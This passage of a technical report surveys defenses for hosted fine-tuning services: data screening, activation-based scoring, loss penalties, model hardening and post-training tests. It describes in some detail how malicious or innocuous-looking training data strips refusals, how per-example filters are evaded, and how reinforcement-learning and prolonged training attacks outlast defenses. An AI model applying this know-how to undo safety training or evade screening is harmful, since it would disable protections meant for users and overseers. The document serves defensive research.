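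Customers like this one may turn to open-weight models. Seven of the eight companies in the Future of Life Institute's comparison had published the weights of at least one model, and the institute found no tamper-resistant safeguards (protections designed to survive further training) on any of these models. A firm that tunes such a model on its own machines may accidentally weaken its refusals, as happened with Llama models trained on everyday instructions. No provider will then test the tuned model or filter its answers, and the firm's end users bear the risk. Closures are only part of the reason for such moves. Axios reports that companies are already turning to open-weight models for lower costs and more control.

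Malicious customers can switch to open models, so closing a fine-tuning service helps mainly while its base model can do things that open models can't. Once open models catch up, closing the service achieves little, and the provider can no longer observe or report these customers.

Closing a fine-tuning service also limits outside research. Betley and colleagues' discovery of emergent misalignment and Fraser and colleagues' tests of GPT-4o-mini both depended on OpenAI's service. Sawers reports that OpenAI added no new models to the platform during the wind-down, so independent researchers could not use it to repeat these experiments on newer models. A provider that closes its service to the public could still admit approved researchers, much as OpenAI gives biologists access to GPT-6 Rosalind. Otherwise, only its own staff will be able to measure how its models respond to fine-tuning.

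A provider starting a new service can begin with a few vetted customers and admit more as its checks improve, an advantage OpenAI no longer had in 2026. Tightening the rules later is harder on honest customers, who by then have built products on models they are about to lose.

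## Screening the training data

Once an admitted customer uploads a training file, the provider can inspect it before using any computing power on the job. Rejecting the file at this point also prevents anyone from getting a model to misuse. The usual method is a content filter like the ones that screen chat messages.

### Microsoft's check, step by step

Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes an automatic check that runs while the service imports the data. It screens for violence, sexual content, self-harm, and hate or unfairness toward groups. If any of this content exceeds a set severity level, the job fails before training starts. Microsoft tells the customer which categories it found, asks them to fix the data and try again, and doesn't charge for the failed job.

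Microsoft doesn't give the severity level. Its ordinary content filter, which screens the prompts and answers of deployed models, has a default threshold of "medium" in all four categories. Customers can configure that filter, but they can't change the thresholds of the fine-tuning check, and custom filters they have set up elsewhere don't affect it.

The check runs in a private workspace for each customer, in the same geographic area as the customer's account. Microsoft stores no training data for the check and keeps only the final verdict on whether the model can be deployed. The uploaded file remains in the customer's Azure storage, where Microsoft encrypts it and the customer can delete it at any time.

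Microsoft wrote this description for GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4. Its service has since added newer models, and Microsoft's manual for them still mentions safety evaluations, so the check probably still runs. The categories may have changed, though, because OpenSkillIndex's *Agent-Skills microsoft-foundry-classic* lists the older description under "Foundry classic", an earlier version of the platform. SkillsMP's *azure-ai-fine-tuning*, a guide for AI coding assistants, mentions a category that the older description lacks. According to the guide, the service may reject reinforcement jobs whose prompts ask the model to show its reasoning step by step, because it classifies them as attempts to extract that reasoning. A firm training a math tutor could easily write such prompts.

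Fraud, malware and bad medical advice are not among the four documented categories. Yang and colleagues used Microsoft's service to train GPT-4o to recommend dangerous drug combinations, and the recommendations in the training data contain no violent or hateful language. A provider that worries about such fine-tuning jobs needs more categories or a different kind of check.

### What other providers disclose

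OpenAI's manual for supervised fine-tuning explains how OpenAI tests the finished model, but describes no check on the content of the training file. However, customers have posted messages from OpenAI rejecting their files. One message, quoted in *Fine-tuning blocked*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, gives two possible reasons: the file contains too many examples that violate OpenAI's usage policies, or it "attempts to create model outputs" that would violate them. "Too many" suggests that OpenAI tolerates a few bad examples. The second reason suggests that it also judges the file's overall purpose.

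The customer in that thread reported that the same file trained GPT-3.5 without trouble but failed on every GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 model. OpenAI's public Moderation API, a service that classifies harmful text, had flagged none of the entries. *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected* describes the same mismatch. If these customers describe their files accurately, OpenAI checks files more strictly for newer models and relies on more than its public classifier. But outsiders can't see the files, so the rejections may have been correct.

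Amazon discloses less about training files. *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, from Amazon's cloud business AWS, covers the prompts and outputs of models in use but doesn't mention training data. Neither a model's developer nor Amazon's Bedrock team has access to customers' training data, according to HKU SPACE's *Security best practices to consider while fine-tuning models in Amazon Bedrock*, a repost of an AWS article. Anthropic therefore can't read the files that customers use to tune Claude 3 Haiku on Bedrock. Software could still scan the files without any employee seeing them, but AWS doesn't describe such a scan.

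Google's safety mitigations for fine-tuning may or may not include a filter on the training file.

### How a per-example filter decides

A per-example filter gives each training example a score s for how harmful it looks. Azure's content classifier, for instance, grades text from 0 to 7 in each category, according to SkillsMP. The provider chooses a threshold τ for single examples and a tolerance k for the file:

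flag example i if sᵢ > τ
reject the file if more than k examples are flagged

A low τ catches more harmful examples and also more harmless ones. With no tolerance (k = 0), these small errors add up quickly. If the filter wrongly flags a fraction f of harmless examples, the chance that it rejects a harmless file of n examples is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If the filter wrongly flags one in 1,000 harmless examples, it rejects about 5% of harmless files with 50 examples, but 63% of those with 1,000. Customers who follow the advice to supply more data are therefore more likely to have their files rejected.

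A tolerance of 1% would let through nearly all of those honest customers' files. It would also let through a file of 1,000 examples with ten harmful ones, and a file containing only ten harmful examples was enough to remove most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals. The provider can reduce this risk by deleting the flagged examples and training on the rest. The customer then pays for a model trained on different data from what they submitted, so the provider should at least tell them which examples it removed.

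Malicious jobs are also rare, so false alarms can far outnumber correct detections. In the earlier example of a service with 100,000 jobs a year, ten of them malicious, a filter that wrongly rejects 1% of harmless files would block about 1,000 harmless jobs and catch at most ten malicious ones.

### Honest data that contains harmful text

Some customers need harmful text in their training files, because a model can hardly learn to moderate content without examples of insults and threats. Anthropic fine-tuned Claude 3 Haiku to moderate comments on internet forums, which included recognizing insults, threats and explicit content. Anthropic's *Fine-tune Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* reports that accuracy rose from 81.5% to 99.6%.

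Microsoft's check rejected a file meant for a similar purpose. Ayala (2025) wrote in *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI* that the check had flagged data for violence, although the data was essential to a classifier. The message included the number 70, apparently a count of lines. Ayala's organization already had approval to modify its content filters, but the approval did not cover training data. In *Mental health training data warning*, a student reported that OpenAI had rejected 800 examples meant for classifying the causes of mental health problems, because the original posts contained disturbing language.

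A filter can avoid many of these errors by scoring the answer separately from the prompt. In a moderation dataset, for example, the user's message contains the threat and the answer is a label such as "threat". Training raises the probability of the label, so the model learns to recognize threats rather than write them. A filter that scores the whole conversation misses this difference.

Separate scoring doesn't help with fiction, where the violence is in the answer itself. *OpenAI Finetuning failed RAI checks, but moderation API didn't* (Cohen, 2024) describes a training file that included film and television dialogue. The file failed Microsoft's check for violence even after Cohen had cleaned it with OpenAI's Moderation API. Cohen took this as proof that the two companies' standards differ, which may well be true, but the posted script sets a very strict threshold and never applies it,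 so it removed only text that the API flagged at its normal setting.

A provider could also approve different thresholds for different customers. AWS's *Amazon Nova now supports the customization of content moderation settings* (2025) announces such an arrangement for two Amazon models when they are in use. Approved businesses can adjust the settings for safety, sensitive content, fairness and security, but not the protections for children and privacy. A training data filter could work the same way for approved moderation companies, with the approval limited to the categories they need.

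### What examples teach together

The main weakness of a per-example filter is that it does not assess what a model would learn from the examples together, and better thresholds cannot fix this. Egler and colleagues classify content filtering as "point-wise" detection and warn that a malicious customer's dataset may appear completely innocuous.

The same limit applies to honest files. Each everyday question in Alpaca is unobjectionable on its own, yet training on 100 of them made one Llama model comply with 75% of harmful requests. To a first approximation, the change in the model's weights is the sum of the changes from the individual examples. Suppose each example pushes the model toward compliance by a small amount a and in a random direction by a much larger amount b. After n examples, the shared pushes add up to na, while the random ones partly cancel and typically reach only about b√n.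 If a is one-fiftieth of b, inspecting a single example is unlikely to reveal the shared push. After 10,000 examples, however, the total shared push is about twice as large as the random one.

One remedy is to have a language model review the whole dataset. It can summarize the data in batches, then describe what a model trained on all of it would learn. The provider can compare this description with the customer's stated purpose. This review could reveal that a shopping assistant's answers always criticize the same company, even though each criticism sounds reasonable. Egler and colleagues built auditing agents that read the training data and question the tuned model.

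Reading every example takes time, so a provider may prefer to read a sample. If 1% of the examples in a large file are suspicious, a random sample of 100 misses all of them more than a third of the time. The reviewer should therefore read small files completely and, for large files, use a filter that takes little compute to select some of the examples to read.

A language model can only identify patterns visible in the text. It would probably summarize Alpaca as "helpful answers to everyday questions", which is accurate and gives no reason for concern. To find out how such a file affects a particular model, the provider has to examine that model's internals.

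### DataShield

*DataShield* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses a model's activations to find the examples in an honest customer's file that are most likely to weaken refusals. It scores each example by how far its answer lies from the model's usual behavior in the direction of compliance, which requires no training run.

To find this direction, they took 100 harmful requests and paired each with a harmful answer and a refusal. They ran both versions through the model and averaged the activations over the words of each answer. At a given layer, the compliance direction v is the difference between the two averages:

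v = mean activation for harmful answers − mean activation for refusals

Some layers separate the two behaviors better than others. For each layer, Zhang and colleagues measured how much the activations vary along v between the two groups (B) and within them (W), and computed

layer score = B ÷ (B + W)

The score approaches 1 when harmful answers and refusals form two tight clusters that are far apart. The method uses only the best layer, which was layer 14 in Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, and layer 19 in Qwen2.5. All three are open-weight models with seven or eight billion parameters.

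The score of a training example compares the customer's answer y′ with the answer y that the model would have given before training. If h is the average activation over an answer at the chosen layer, then

compliance shift = (h(y′) − h(y)) · v

The dot product measures only the part of the difference that lies along v, which is scaled to length 1. A long, eager answer to a question that the model would have answered cautiously gets a high score. Generating the model's own answer to every prompt would be slow, so Zhang and colleagues use the activation at the last token of the prompt in place of h(y). They report that this shortcut correlates strongly with changes in compliance.

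#### Tuned models still recognize harmful requests

The method is based on an explanation of why harmless data weakens refusals. Zhang and colleagues found a second direction, the difference between activations for harmless and harmful prompts. It indicates whether the model represents a request as harmful. In the middle layers, this direction was almost at right angles to the compliance direction, so a model can become much more compliant without changing which requests it represents as harmful.

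After harmless fine-tuning, Llama 3 showed this pattern on a set of harmful requests called DirectHarm4. From the middle layers onward, its activations shifted strongly toward compliance. They shifted only slightly toward "harmless", and harmful and harmless prompts still formed separate groups in the researchers' plots. This agrees with the earlier finding that a simple classifier could still tell the two apart in weakened Llama models. Both results show that the information is still present in the tuned model, but not that the model uses it when answering.

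#### How well the scores predict damage

To test the scores, Zhang and colleagues ranked the examples in Alpaca and Dolly and trained adapters on the 1,000 highest-scoring, the 1,000 lowest-scoring, or 1,000 random examples. They did the same with rankings from other methods, including Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta that evaluates each example by itself. The table shows the harmful response rate on DirectHarm4.

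| Model and training data | Before training | Random | DataShield, highest | DataShield, lowest | Llama Guard, highest | Llama Guard, lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, Alpaca | 12.8% | 36.8% | 63.8% | 1.5% | 43.8% | 18.8% |
| Llama 3, Dolly | 12.8% | 37.0% | 91.0% | 2.0% | 82.5% | 66.8% |
| Llama 3.1, Alpaca | 11.0% | 26.3% | 47.0% | 0.8% | 40.3% | 18.8% |
| Llama 3.1, Dolly | 11.0% | 21.5% | 84.8% | 3.3% | 40.8% | 55.3% |
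| Qwen2.5, Alpaca | 9.5% | 26.3% | 45.5% | 0.0% | 44.3% | 27.5% |
| Qwen2.5, Dolly | 9.5% | 26.8% | 83.5% | 10.2% | 80.0% | 51.0% |

DataShield's lowest-scoring examples left five of the six models safer than before training, and the sixth about the same. Llama Guard did much worse. On Dolly, the examples it rated safest did more damage than random ones in all three models, and in Llama 3.1 they did more damage than the examples it rated most dangerous. A low score from a per-example filter is therefore not evidence that training on the example will leave refusals intact.

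Providers can't usually choose the best 1,000 examples from a customer's file, so a second test is closer to practice. Zhang and colleagues took 10,000 examples from each collection, removed the 20% with the highest scores and trained on the rest. After training on Alpaca, Llama 3.1's harmful response rate was 61.8% without filtering and 32.5% with it. Removing the same share with GradSafe, which estimates how each example would change the weights, only lowered the rate to 58.3%, so the improvement didn't come merely from using a smaller file. LARF, another method based on activations, lowered it to 39.5%.

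Filtering still left some models far less safe than before training. Llama 3 started at 12.8%, rose to 79% after training on all the Dolly examples, and was still at 60% after DataShield removed a fifth of them. The comparison for Qwen2.5 on Dolly is unreliable because its unfiltered results on all three safety tests are identical to those of a different method on Llama 3, probably because of a copying error. Only Llama Guard judged the models' answers, and a second judge would have made the results more convincing.

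Removing a fifth of the data is a large loss for an honest customer. Zhang and colleagues found that open-ended questions with long answers tend to do the most damage, but a help desk or a writing assistant needs these examples. The filter also removes 20% of every file, whether it is harmless or damaging. With unfiltered Alpaca data, Llama 3's score rose only to 23.8%, and removing 2,000 examples improved it by less than ten points.

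DataShield is meant to prevent accidents, and its success on Alpaca and Dolly doesn't show that it would stop a malicious customer. The direction it uses also represents compliance with harmful requests, so a file that teaches a medical assistant to favor one company's drug may not move the model along that direction at all.

### Persona vectors

*Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025), published by Anthropic, applies the same idea to character traits. The researchers start from a plain-language description of a trait and have a language model write instructions that encourage or discourage the trait. They then subtract the average activation for answers without the trait from the average for answers with it. Their main examples were malice, flattery and making things up, and they used Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B.

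To screen data, they measure how far the training answers lie from the model's own answers along the trait's direction, as DataShield does for compliance. Unlike DataShield, they also average this difference over the whole dataset, which predicts how strongly the tuned model will show the trait. A provider can use the average to decide whether to accept or reject a job, whereas a ranking only shows which examples to remove first. In tests on real conversations, the method also found trait-strengthening examples that a language model used as a filter had missed.

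A provider would probably want one activation direction for compliance, to detect the loss of refusals, and another for malice, to detect the sort of change seen in emergent misalignment. However, the provider has to name each trait in advance. If nobody defines a direction for "dislikes a certain drug company", the provider can't tell from activations that a file teaches it.

### What screening needs, and what privacy promises rule out

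| Method | Access to the model | Computing cost | Private data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-example filter | None, since a separate classifier does the work | Low | Software reads each example and can keep only the score |
| Dataset-level review | None, but the reviewer must be a capable language model | Higher, and grows with the share of the file it reads | The summary itself may contain private details |
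| DataShield | Activations, and 100 pairs of harmful answers and refusals | About one pass through the model per example | The base model reads the file, and only scores need to remain |
| Persona vectors | Activations, and a description of each trait | One pass per example, plus the model's own answers for comparison | As with DataShield |

DataShield's compute requirements should be acceptable for most services. One training pass over an example takes roughly two to three times as much compute as running the model on it, so scoring a file once would add perhaps 10% to 20% to the compute used by a job with three epochs.

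Privacy promises are a harder constraint, but they still allow automated screening. Microsoft's existing check complies with its promises because software reads the data in a private workspace and Microsoft keeps only a verdict. An activation score could work the same way. A clinic's training file might contain patients' histories, but a number for each example reveals almost nothing about the patients. A written summary is riskier, so a provider that uses one should delete it after the decision or store it with the customer's own data.

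The promises limit what a provider can learn from past cases. Microsoft promises not to use customer data to improve its own or other companies' products without explicit permission, which appears to rule out collecting rejected files to train a better filter. Since the evaluation stores no training data, its engineers also can't check old rejections for mistakes unless customers agree to share their files. Otherwise, they have to measure the filter's errors on public or artificial data, which may differ considerably from what customers upload.

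When a developer's model runs on another company's cloud, the check has to run where both the training file and the model's activations are available. On Bedrock, Anthropic knows Claude's internals best but has no access to the customer's data. It could give Amazon a compliance direction and a threshold, and Amazon's software could then return a verdict without showing the file to either company's staff. If the verdict were disputed, the customer could let a reviewer read the flagged examples.

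A provider can also make narrower promises for stronger models. AWS, for example, keeps all prompts and outputs of Claude Fable 5 for up to 30 days to detect abuse, with a temporary exception for some customers. A similar rule for training files would let a provider re-examine a suspicious job when a better detector became available. But it would also drive away some hospitals and law firms, which may not be allowed to share their records on those terms.

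## Training so that safety behavior survives

A provider that has promised not to read or keep its customers' training files still runs the training, so it can add its own examples, change the loss, cap the learning rate or give some of the customer's examples less weight. The customer can't switch any of this off. The provider doesn't have to decide whether a file is malicious, because it trains on the file either way and tries to keep the model's refusals intact. This also protects honest customers, whose ordinary data can weaken refusals by accident.

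The provider can make the base model's safety behavior harder to weaken before offering the model for fine-tuning. It can also intervene during each fine-tuning job.

### Hardening the base model

*Antibody* describes a defense that uses both opportunities. In the first half, the provider simulates a malicious job over and over during its own safety training. It takes one small step that makes harmful answers more probable and measures how much the loss on those answers falls:

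drop = L_harm(θ) − L_harm(θ′)

θ is the model's weights, θ′ is the weights after the simulated step, and L_harm is the loss on a collection of harmful answers. Training penalizes the drop in L_harm from θ to θ′, so the model ends up at weights where a harmful step has little effect. A further term trains the model to refuse even at θ′, after the simulated attack has begun to work.

Penalizing the drop was not enough alone. After fine-tuning on math problems with 20% harmful examples mixed in, Llama-2-7B had a harmful response rate of 23.9% with no defense and 13.0% with this penalty. The full method, which includes a part that runs during fine-tuning, reduced the rate to 1.2%.

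*Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (Akram, Yenugu and colleagues, 2026) combined two older ways of hardening a model. Booster penalizes the drop much as above. Vaccine disturbs the model's activations during safety training so that refusals survive similar disturbances later. After an attack with 500 harmful examples, the combination produced the least harmful text according to OpenAI's moderation classifier, but it refused only 20% of the test requests, while Booster alone refused 50%. The researchers suggest that a provider may have to choose between milder answers and more refusals. The evidence is very weak because the test had only ten requests, a second run of the same combination refused 40% of them, and there was no undefended model for comparison.

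Hardening is convenient for a provider because it only has to be done once. Akram and colleagues estimate that a training step of their method takes about as much compute as four ordinary ones, but customers' jobs run as before. A developer whose model runs on another company's cloud could also harden it before handing it over, without seeing customers' files.

### Giving suspicious examples less weight

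The second half of *Antibody* works during the job. For each training example, the provider compares how probable the model finds the customer's answer with how probable it finds a stock refusal:

r = log [ p(customer's answer | prompt) ÷ p(refusal | prompt) ]

A safety-trained model is more likely to refuse a harmful request than answer it, so harmful examples get low scores. The provider gives each example in a batch a weight proportional to exp(r/τ), where r is the example's score and τ controls how much the weights differ. With τ = 1, examples that score 2 and −1 in a batch of two get 95% and 5% of the weight.

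This method is a sort of filter, although it never rejects an example, and like a filter it can hinder legitimate fine-tuning. A hospital that tunes a model to stop refusing harmless medical questions would probably pay for training that mostly ignores its examples, because the model initially tends to refuse those questions too.

### Holding the model to its old answers

Another approach leaves the customer's examples alone and adds something to the loss. The simplest addition is a supply of refusals for the model to practice on. Lisa, a method from 2024, alternates between the customer's examples and the provider's safety examples, and also limits how far the weights can move. A more targeted version compares the tuned model with the base model on a list of harmful requests and penalizes any difference:

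L(θ) = L_task(θ; D) + λ · (1/|S|) · Σ KL(p_θ(·|x) ‖ p_base(·|x)), summed over all x in S

The symbols mean the following:

- θ is the set of weights that training may change, usually the adapter.
- D is the customer's training file, and L_task is the ordinary loss on it.
- S is the provider's list of safety prompts, and |S| is their number.
- p_θ(·|x) and p_base(·|x) are the probabilities that the tuned and the base model give to each possible next token after prompt x.
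- KL is the divergence, Σᵥ p_θ(v|x) log [p_θ(v|x) ÷ p_base(v|x)], which is zero if the two models agree.
- λ is the weight the provider puts on agreement.

Suppose a model can open its answer to a harmful request only by refusing or complying, and the base model refuses 98% of the time. Fine-tuning could produce any of three models. Model A fits the customer's data best but has nearly stopped refusing, while model C refuses almost as often as the base model but has learned less of the task.

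| Tuned model | Task loss | Chance of refusing | Divergence | Total at λ = 0 | Total at λ = 0.1 | Total at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 10% | 3.20 | **0.50** | 0.82 | 3.70 |
| B | 0.55 | 80% | 0.30 | 0.55 | **0.58** | 0.85 |
| C | 0.70 | 97% | 0.002 | 0.70 | 0.70 | **0.70** |

Training minimizes the total, and the lowest value, shown in bold, is at A when λ = 0, at B when λ = 0.1, and at C when λ = 1. The increase in task loss makes the model worse at the customer's task. A task loss of 0.50 means the model typically gives each token of the customer's answers a probability of about 61%. This falls to 58% at B, which the customer may not notice, and to 50% at C.

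Real models can offer a better bargain than this. Lu, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Anchor*, trained Llama-3.1-8B to label film reviews as positive or negative, with 10% harmful examples in the file. Without the penalty, the model complied with 67.8% of harmful requests and labeled 94.6% of reviews correctly. At λ = 50 these figures were 5.8% and 94.2%, and at λ = 200 they were 4.1% and 92.9%. (Their penalty measures a distance between activations, so these values of λ aren't comparable with those in the table.)

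A higher λ is not always better, however. *Surgery* reports that raising λ from 300 to 500 on Qwen2.5-14B increased the harmful response rate from 11.3% to 22.2% and cut accuracy on math problems from 90.8% to 86.7%. The example above assumes that training finds the lowest total, but a real run may not. A provider therefore has to choose λ by testing different values on its own model.

### What to hold in place

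The methods differ mainly in which part of the model they compare. Lu and colleagues use the final hidden state, the last set of activations before the model scores possible next tokens. They store this state for eight harmful requests and penalize the squared distance from it during fine-tuning. Using even one request brought the harmful response rate down to about 6%, apparently because a safety-trained model's final states are nearly the same for very different harmful requests. Applying the penalty to an earlier layer left the rate above 50%. Later layers can undo what an earlier one preserves, but no layers come after the final state.

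*Surgery* acts on attention heads, the components that determine which earlier tokens a model uses. Many heads direct much of their attention to a single token, usually the first, and the defense penalizes heads that do this more for harmful answers than for refusals. The paper's explanation of why this works is shaky because it describes the effect of disabling these heads in two contradictory ways, but the measured results don't depend on that explanation.

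Tian and colleagues found that constraining only the start of an answer is not enough. After harmful training, a code model sometimes began with a refusal and then gave the harmful answer anyway. It did so on 22 of the 32 requests where its probability of opening with a refusal was above 90%. Their defense, SAFEHOLD, therefore has two terms. The first is the divergence in the formula above, applied to the first token of the answer to each of eight harmful prompts. The second trains the model to produce a complete refusal to each prompt. Averaged over five models, attacks succeeded 71.9% of the time with only the first term, 43.3% with only the second and 23.1% with both.

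The extra computation can be modest. Training was 7% slower when Lu and colleagues used eight stored requests. *Surgery* lengthened a job from 0.19 to 0.24 hours, while Lisa more than doubled the job's length.

### How well the defenses work

The table gives each method's main results, with and without the defense.

| Study | Model | Harmful share of the file | Harmful response rate, without | With | Task accuracy, without | With |
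|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Antibody* | Llama-2-7B | 20% | 23.9% | 1.2% | 10.9% | 15.1% |
| *Antibody* | Gemma-2-9B | 20% | 32.1% | 0.9% | 56.7% | 57.4% |
| *Surgery* | Llama-3-8B | 10% | 27.6% | 8.9% | 64.7% | 68.5% |
| *Surgery* | Qwen2.5-14B | 10% | 27.3% | 11.3% | 90.7% | 89.7% |
| Lu and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 10% | 70.7% | 5.7% | 78.1% | 78.2% |
| Tian and colleagues | Five models, 3 to 8 billion weights | 100% | 95.1% | 23.1% | 38.2% | 48.4% |

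The largest loss of accuracy in the table is one percentage point, and accuracy often rises, perhaps because the defended model spends less of its training on harmful examples unrelated to the task. For the last row, Tian and colleagues trained only on harmful examples, so there was no customer's task to learn, and they measured accuracy with a general programming test. Their result shows that the defense limits the damage harmful data does to a model's coding, but not how much accuracy an honest customer would lose.

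*Antibody* did less well on open-ended writing. On a set of general instructions, it lowered the harmful response rate only from 39.5% to 24.2%, and the quality score fell from 61.4% to 58.1%. Lu and colleagues' penalty worked about as well on such instructions as on other tasks, lowering the harmful response rate from 74.2% to 6.2% and raising the quality score from 43.9% to 45.8%. These methods can also help when nobody means harm. After training on math problems alone, Llama-3-8B had a harmful response rate of 15.1% without *Surgery*'s penalty and 5.5% with it, and it solved slightly more of the problems with the penalty.

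### Comparing defenses fairly

This table is not a sound basis for ranking the methods. Lu and colleagues' defense left a harmful response rate of 5.7% in their own tests, but attacks succeeded 73.1% of the time on average when Tian and colleagues tested it. Tian and colleagues used fully harmful files, a learning rate 20 times as high, different models and a different judge, any of which could account for much of the gap. Each of these teams also found that its own method protected refusals best.

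*SafeTuneBed* (Hossain, Vajpayee and Rambhatla, 2025) found that researchers had tested over 60% of 24 recent defenses on a combination of datasets used for no other method. Its toolkit runs different defenses through the same procedure, which starts from the same model, trains it on seven kinds of task with 0%, 5% or 30% harmful examples, and measures safety separately from general ability.

The trial comparison on Llama-2-7B tested Lisa with and without harmful examples in the training data. When 30% harmful examples were mixed into Alpaca, the collection of everyday instructions, the harmful response rate was 18.6% with Lisa and 38.5% without a defense. With no harmful examples, Lisa did worse than undefended training, with harmful response rates of up to 39% on some tasks. Testing only with harmful examples would have missed this. Nearly all of a provider's jobs are harmless, so a defense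 like this could make the service as a whole less safe.

The procedure also has gaps. Hossain and colleagues count every answer without a refusal phrase as a successful attack, even if it is nonsense. They also measure general knowledge and conversation rather than the task in the training file, so their scores don't show whether a defense stopped the model from learning what the customer paid for. A provider that compares defenses should add a test of that task, use its own model, and keep the learning rate the same, which can matter as much as the method. At ten times *Surgery*'s usual learning rate, the defended model's harmful response rate rose from 8.9% to 23.3%, and its math accuracy collapsed to 6.2%. This is another reason for a provider to cap the learning rate.

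### Reinforcement fine-tuning

All of these results come from supervised jobs. *TokenBuncher* (Feng, Wei and colleagues, 2026) found that malicious reinforcement learning jobs removed refusals more thoroughly than supervised ones and did less damage to the model's other abilities. Defenses built for supervised jobs barely helped against these attacks. Two of them, RepNoise and CTRAP, lowered the harmfulness score by 2.7% and 10.1%.

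Feng and colleagues' own defense, TokenBuncher, exploits the fact that reinforcement learning needs varied responses. If the model writes four responses to a prompt and the grader gives them 0, 0, 0 and 1, the average is 0.25, so training makes the last response more likely and the others less likely. If all four responses are the same refusal, they all get the same score, and training doesn't make any of them more or less likely.

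The usual measure of this variety is entropy:

H = −Σᵥ p(v) log p(v)

where p(v) is the probability of token v coming next. If two tokens are equally likely, H is 0.69. If one has a probability of 99% and the other 1%, H is 0.06. Before offering the model to customers, the provider runs reinforcement learning of its own that rewards low entropy on harmful requests, until the model gives practically the same safe response every time.

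A second component targets attackers who get past this. On harmful requests, it adds a little random noise to the probabilities of very unlikely tokens. In normal use the model almost never picks these tokens, so the noise makes no difference. An attacker's training has to move probability toward these tokens, which amplifies the noise until the model can no longer do the harmful task competently.

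Across three models and four reinforcement learning algorithms, the TokenBuncher defense lowered the harmfulness score by 52.4% and reduced performance on ordinary tasks by about 0.3%. It also remained effective when the researchers varied the attacker's settings, data and reward. When the attacker began with a supervised job, however, the researchers paired TokenBuncher with a defense made for supervised training. A provider that offers both supervised and reinforcement learning jobs should therefore test them in sequence, since a customer may be able to run one after the other.

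The provider of a closed service also chooses the reinforcement learning algorithm. Common algorithms include a penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model, much like the λ term above. But they apply this penalty to the prompts in the customer's file, so a provider that wants to protect refusals in every job would have to add its own safety prompts.

TokenBuncher doesn't change the model's behavior on ordinary questions, so it probably would not have prevented the misalignment that OpenAI's researchers produced in o3-mini with a grader that rewarded wrong answers to harmless questions.

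### Attackers that the tests leave out

The models in the supervised tests have between 3 and 14 billion weights, and anyone can download them. No provider has published comparable measurements for a large closed model, so it's unknown whether the same penalties would work on one, or what λ they would need.

The harmful data is also unusually easy to recognize. Most of these studies take it from BeaverTails, a public collection of harmful questions and answers. Lu and colleagues split it into the attacker's examples, the provider's safety prompts and the test requests. A real provider would have to write its safety prompts without knowing what the attacker will ask for. *Surgery* offers some reassurance because its defense also worked on two other sets of harmful requests, lowering the rates from about 30% to 9.5% and 13.0%.

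Few of the researchers tested an attacker who knows about the defense and adapts to it. Lu and colleagues partly tested this by training a model to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger appeared. Their penalty cut the harmful response rate on triggered requests from 65.7% to 4.7%, but the attacker did not try to get around the penalty.

A larger gap is that these methods protect little besides refusals. The medical firm that trains its model to favor one company's drug doesn't need the model to answer any harmful requests. The λ term compares the two models only on the prompts in S, none of which concern the choice between two legal drugs. The provider could add ordinary medical questions to S, but that would restrict the very changes that honest medical customers are paying to make.

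### What happens when training continues

An attacker can also train for longer. In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) applied six methods of hardening a base model to four open-weight models, then trained each hardened model on 9,000 harmful examples for three epochs (3,375 steps) at three learning rates. In all 72 runs, the model was more harmful at the end than at the start, with harmfulness rising by an average of 0.37 on a scale from 0 to 1. The defenses made practically no difference on Llama-3.1-8B at the highest learning rate, where the defended models ended between 0.515 and 0.527 and the undefended one at 0.528.

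One defense, VAA, kept the harmfulness of a model named Zephyr below 0.07 throughout the attack. But it had already made the model considerably less capable before the attack began, with a score of 0.425 on a set of general tests against 0.664 for the undefended version. In some other runs, the model became harmful but lost much of its ability, which would also make it less useful to an attacker.

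Zloczower and colleagues had released weights in mind, where the attacker decides how long to train and the developer can no longer intervene. On a hosted service the provider can limit training, but the limit helps only if it ends the job before the protection wears off. In most of the 72 runs, harmfulness rose within the first epoch, which was 9,000 examples. An ordinary job may need more training than that. The math jobs in *Antibody*'s tests made 20 passes over 1,000 examples, or 20,000 in total. Providers also can't use Zloczower and colleagues' curves to decide where to set the limit, because the learning rate was still warming up in the early steps, and an attacker who planned a shorter run could do more damage in the same number of steps.

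The study also left out defenses that need the provider's control during the job, and some evidence suggests that these last longer. Lu and colleagues' penalty kept working for 50 epochs, while the older defenses they tested let the harmful response rate climb above 30% within ten. With SAFEHOLD, the average success rate of attacks fell from 36.3% in the first epoch to 23.1% in the second, as the model kept training on refusals. But Lisa, which also runs during the job, did poorly in Lu and colleagues' tests, probably because it limits how far the weights move rather than what the model answers. In a separate experiment, they kept the weights at a nearly constant distance from the base model, and the harmful response rate still rose from 8% to 73% between steps 60 and 600.

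A provider with a hosted service therefore has reason to keep a penalty active throughout every job and to add hardening and step limits to it. It also has to count steps across jobs, because a customer who reaches the limit can start another job from the tuned model. In that job, p_base should still come from the provider's original model. Otherwise the penalty would keep the new model close to one whose refusals the first job may have weakened.

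## Testing the tuned model before release

A provider can't be sure that a fine-tuned model still refuses harmful requests until it tests the model, whatever it did during training. Testing is also the provider's last chance to stop a harmful model before anyone uses it. OpenAI and Microsoft both run automatic tests at this stage, and researchers have built more thorough ones in which a language model investigates the fine-tuning job.

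### The tests that OpenAI and Microsoft run

When a job finishes, OpenAI tests the tuned model in 13 categories. Eight concern hateful, threatening, violent or sexual text and self-harm, with separate categories for sexual content about minors and for instructions on how to hurt oneself. The other five are help with illegal acts, propaganda, advice that breaks OpenAI's policies, and two levels of sensitive data. For each category, the test amounts to computing

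failure rate = answers that fail ÷ answers tested

If this rate is above the category's threshold, OpenAI blocks the model from deployment. Its manual gives neither the thresholds nor the number of test prompts, so a customer can't tell how much harmful behavior a passing model may still show. OpenAI advises customers to run their own safety tests as well.

Microsoft simulates a conversation with the tuned model and checks the answers for the same four kinds of content it looks for in the training data. It says it tests its base models the same way. If harmful answers are too frequent, the customer can't deploy the model. The service records only "deployable" or "not deployable".

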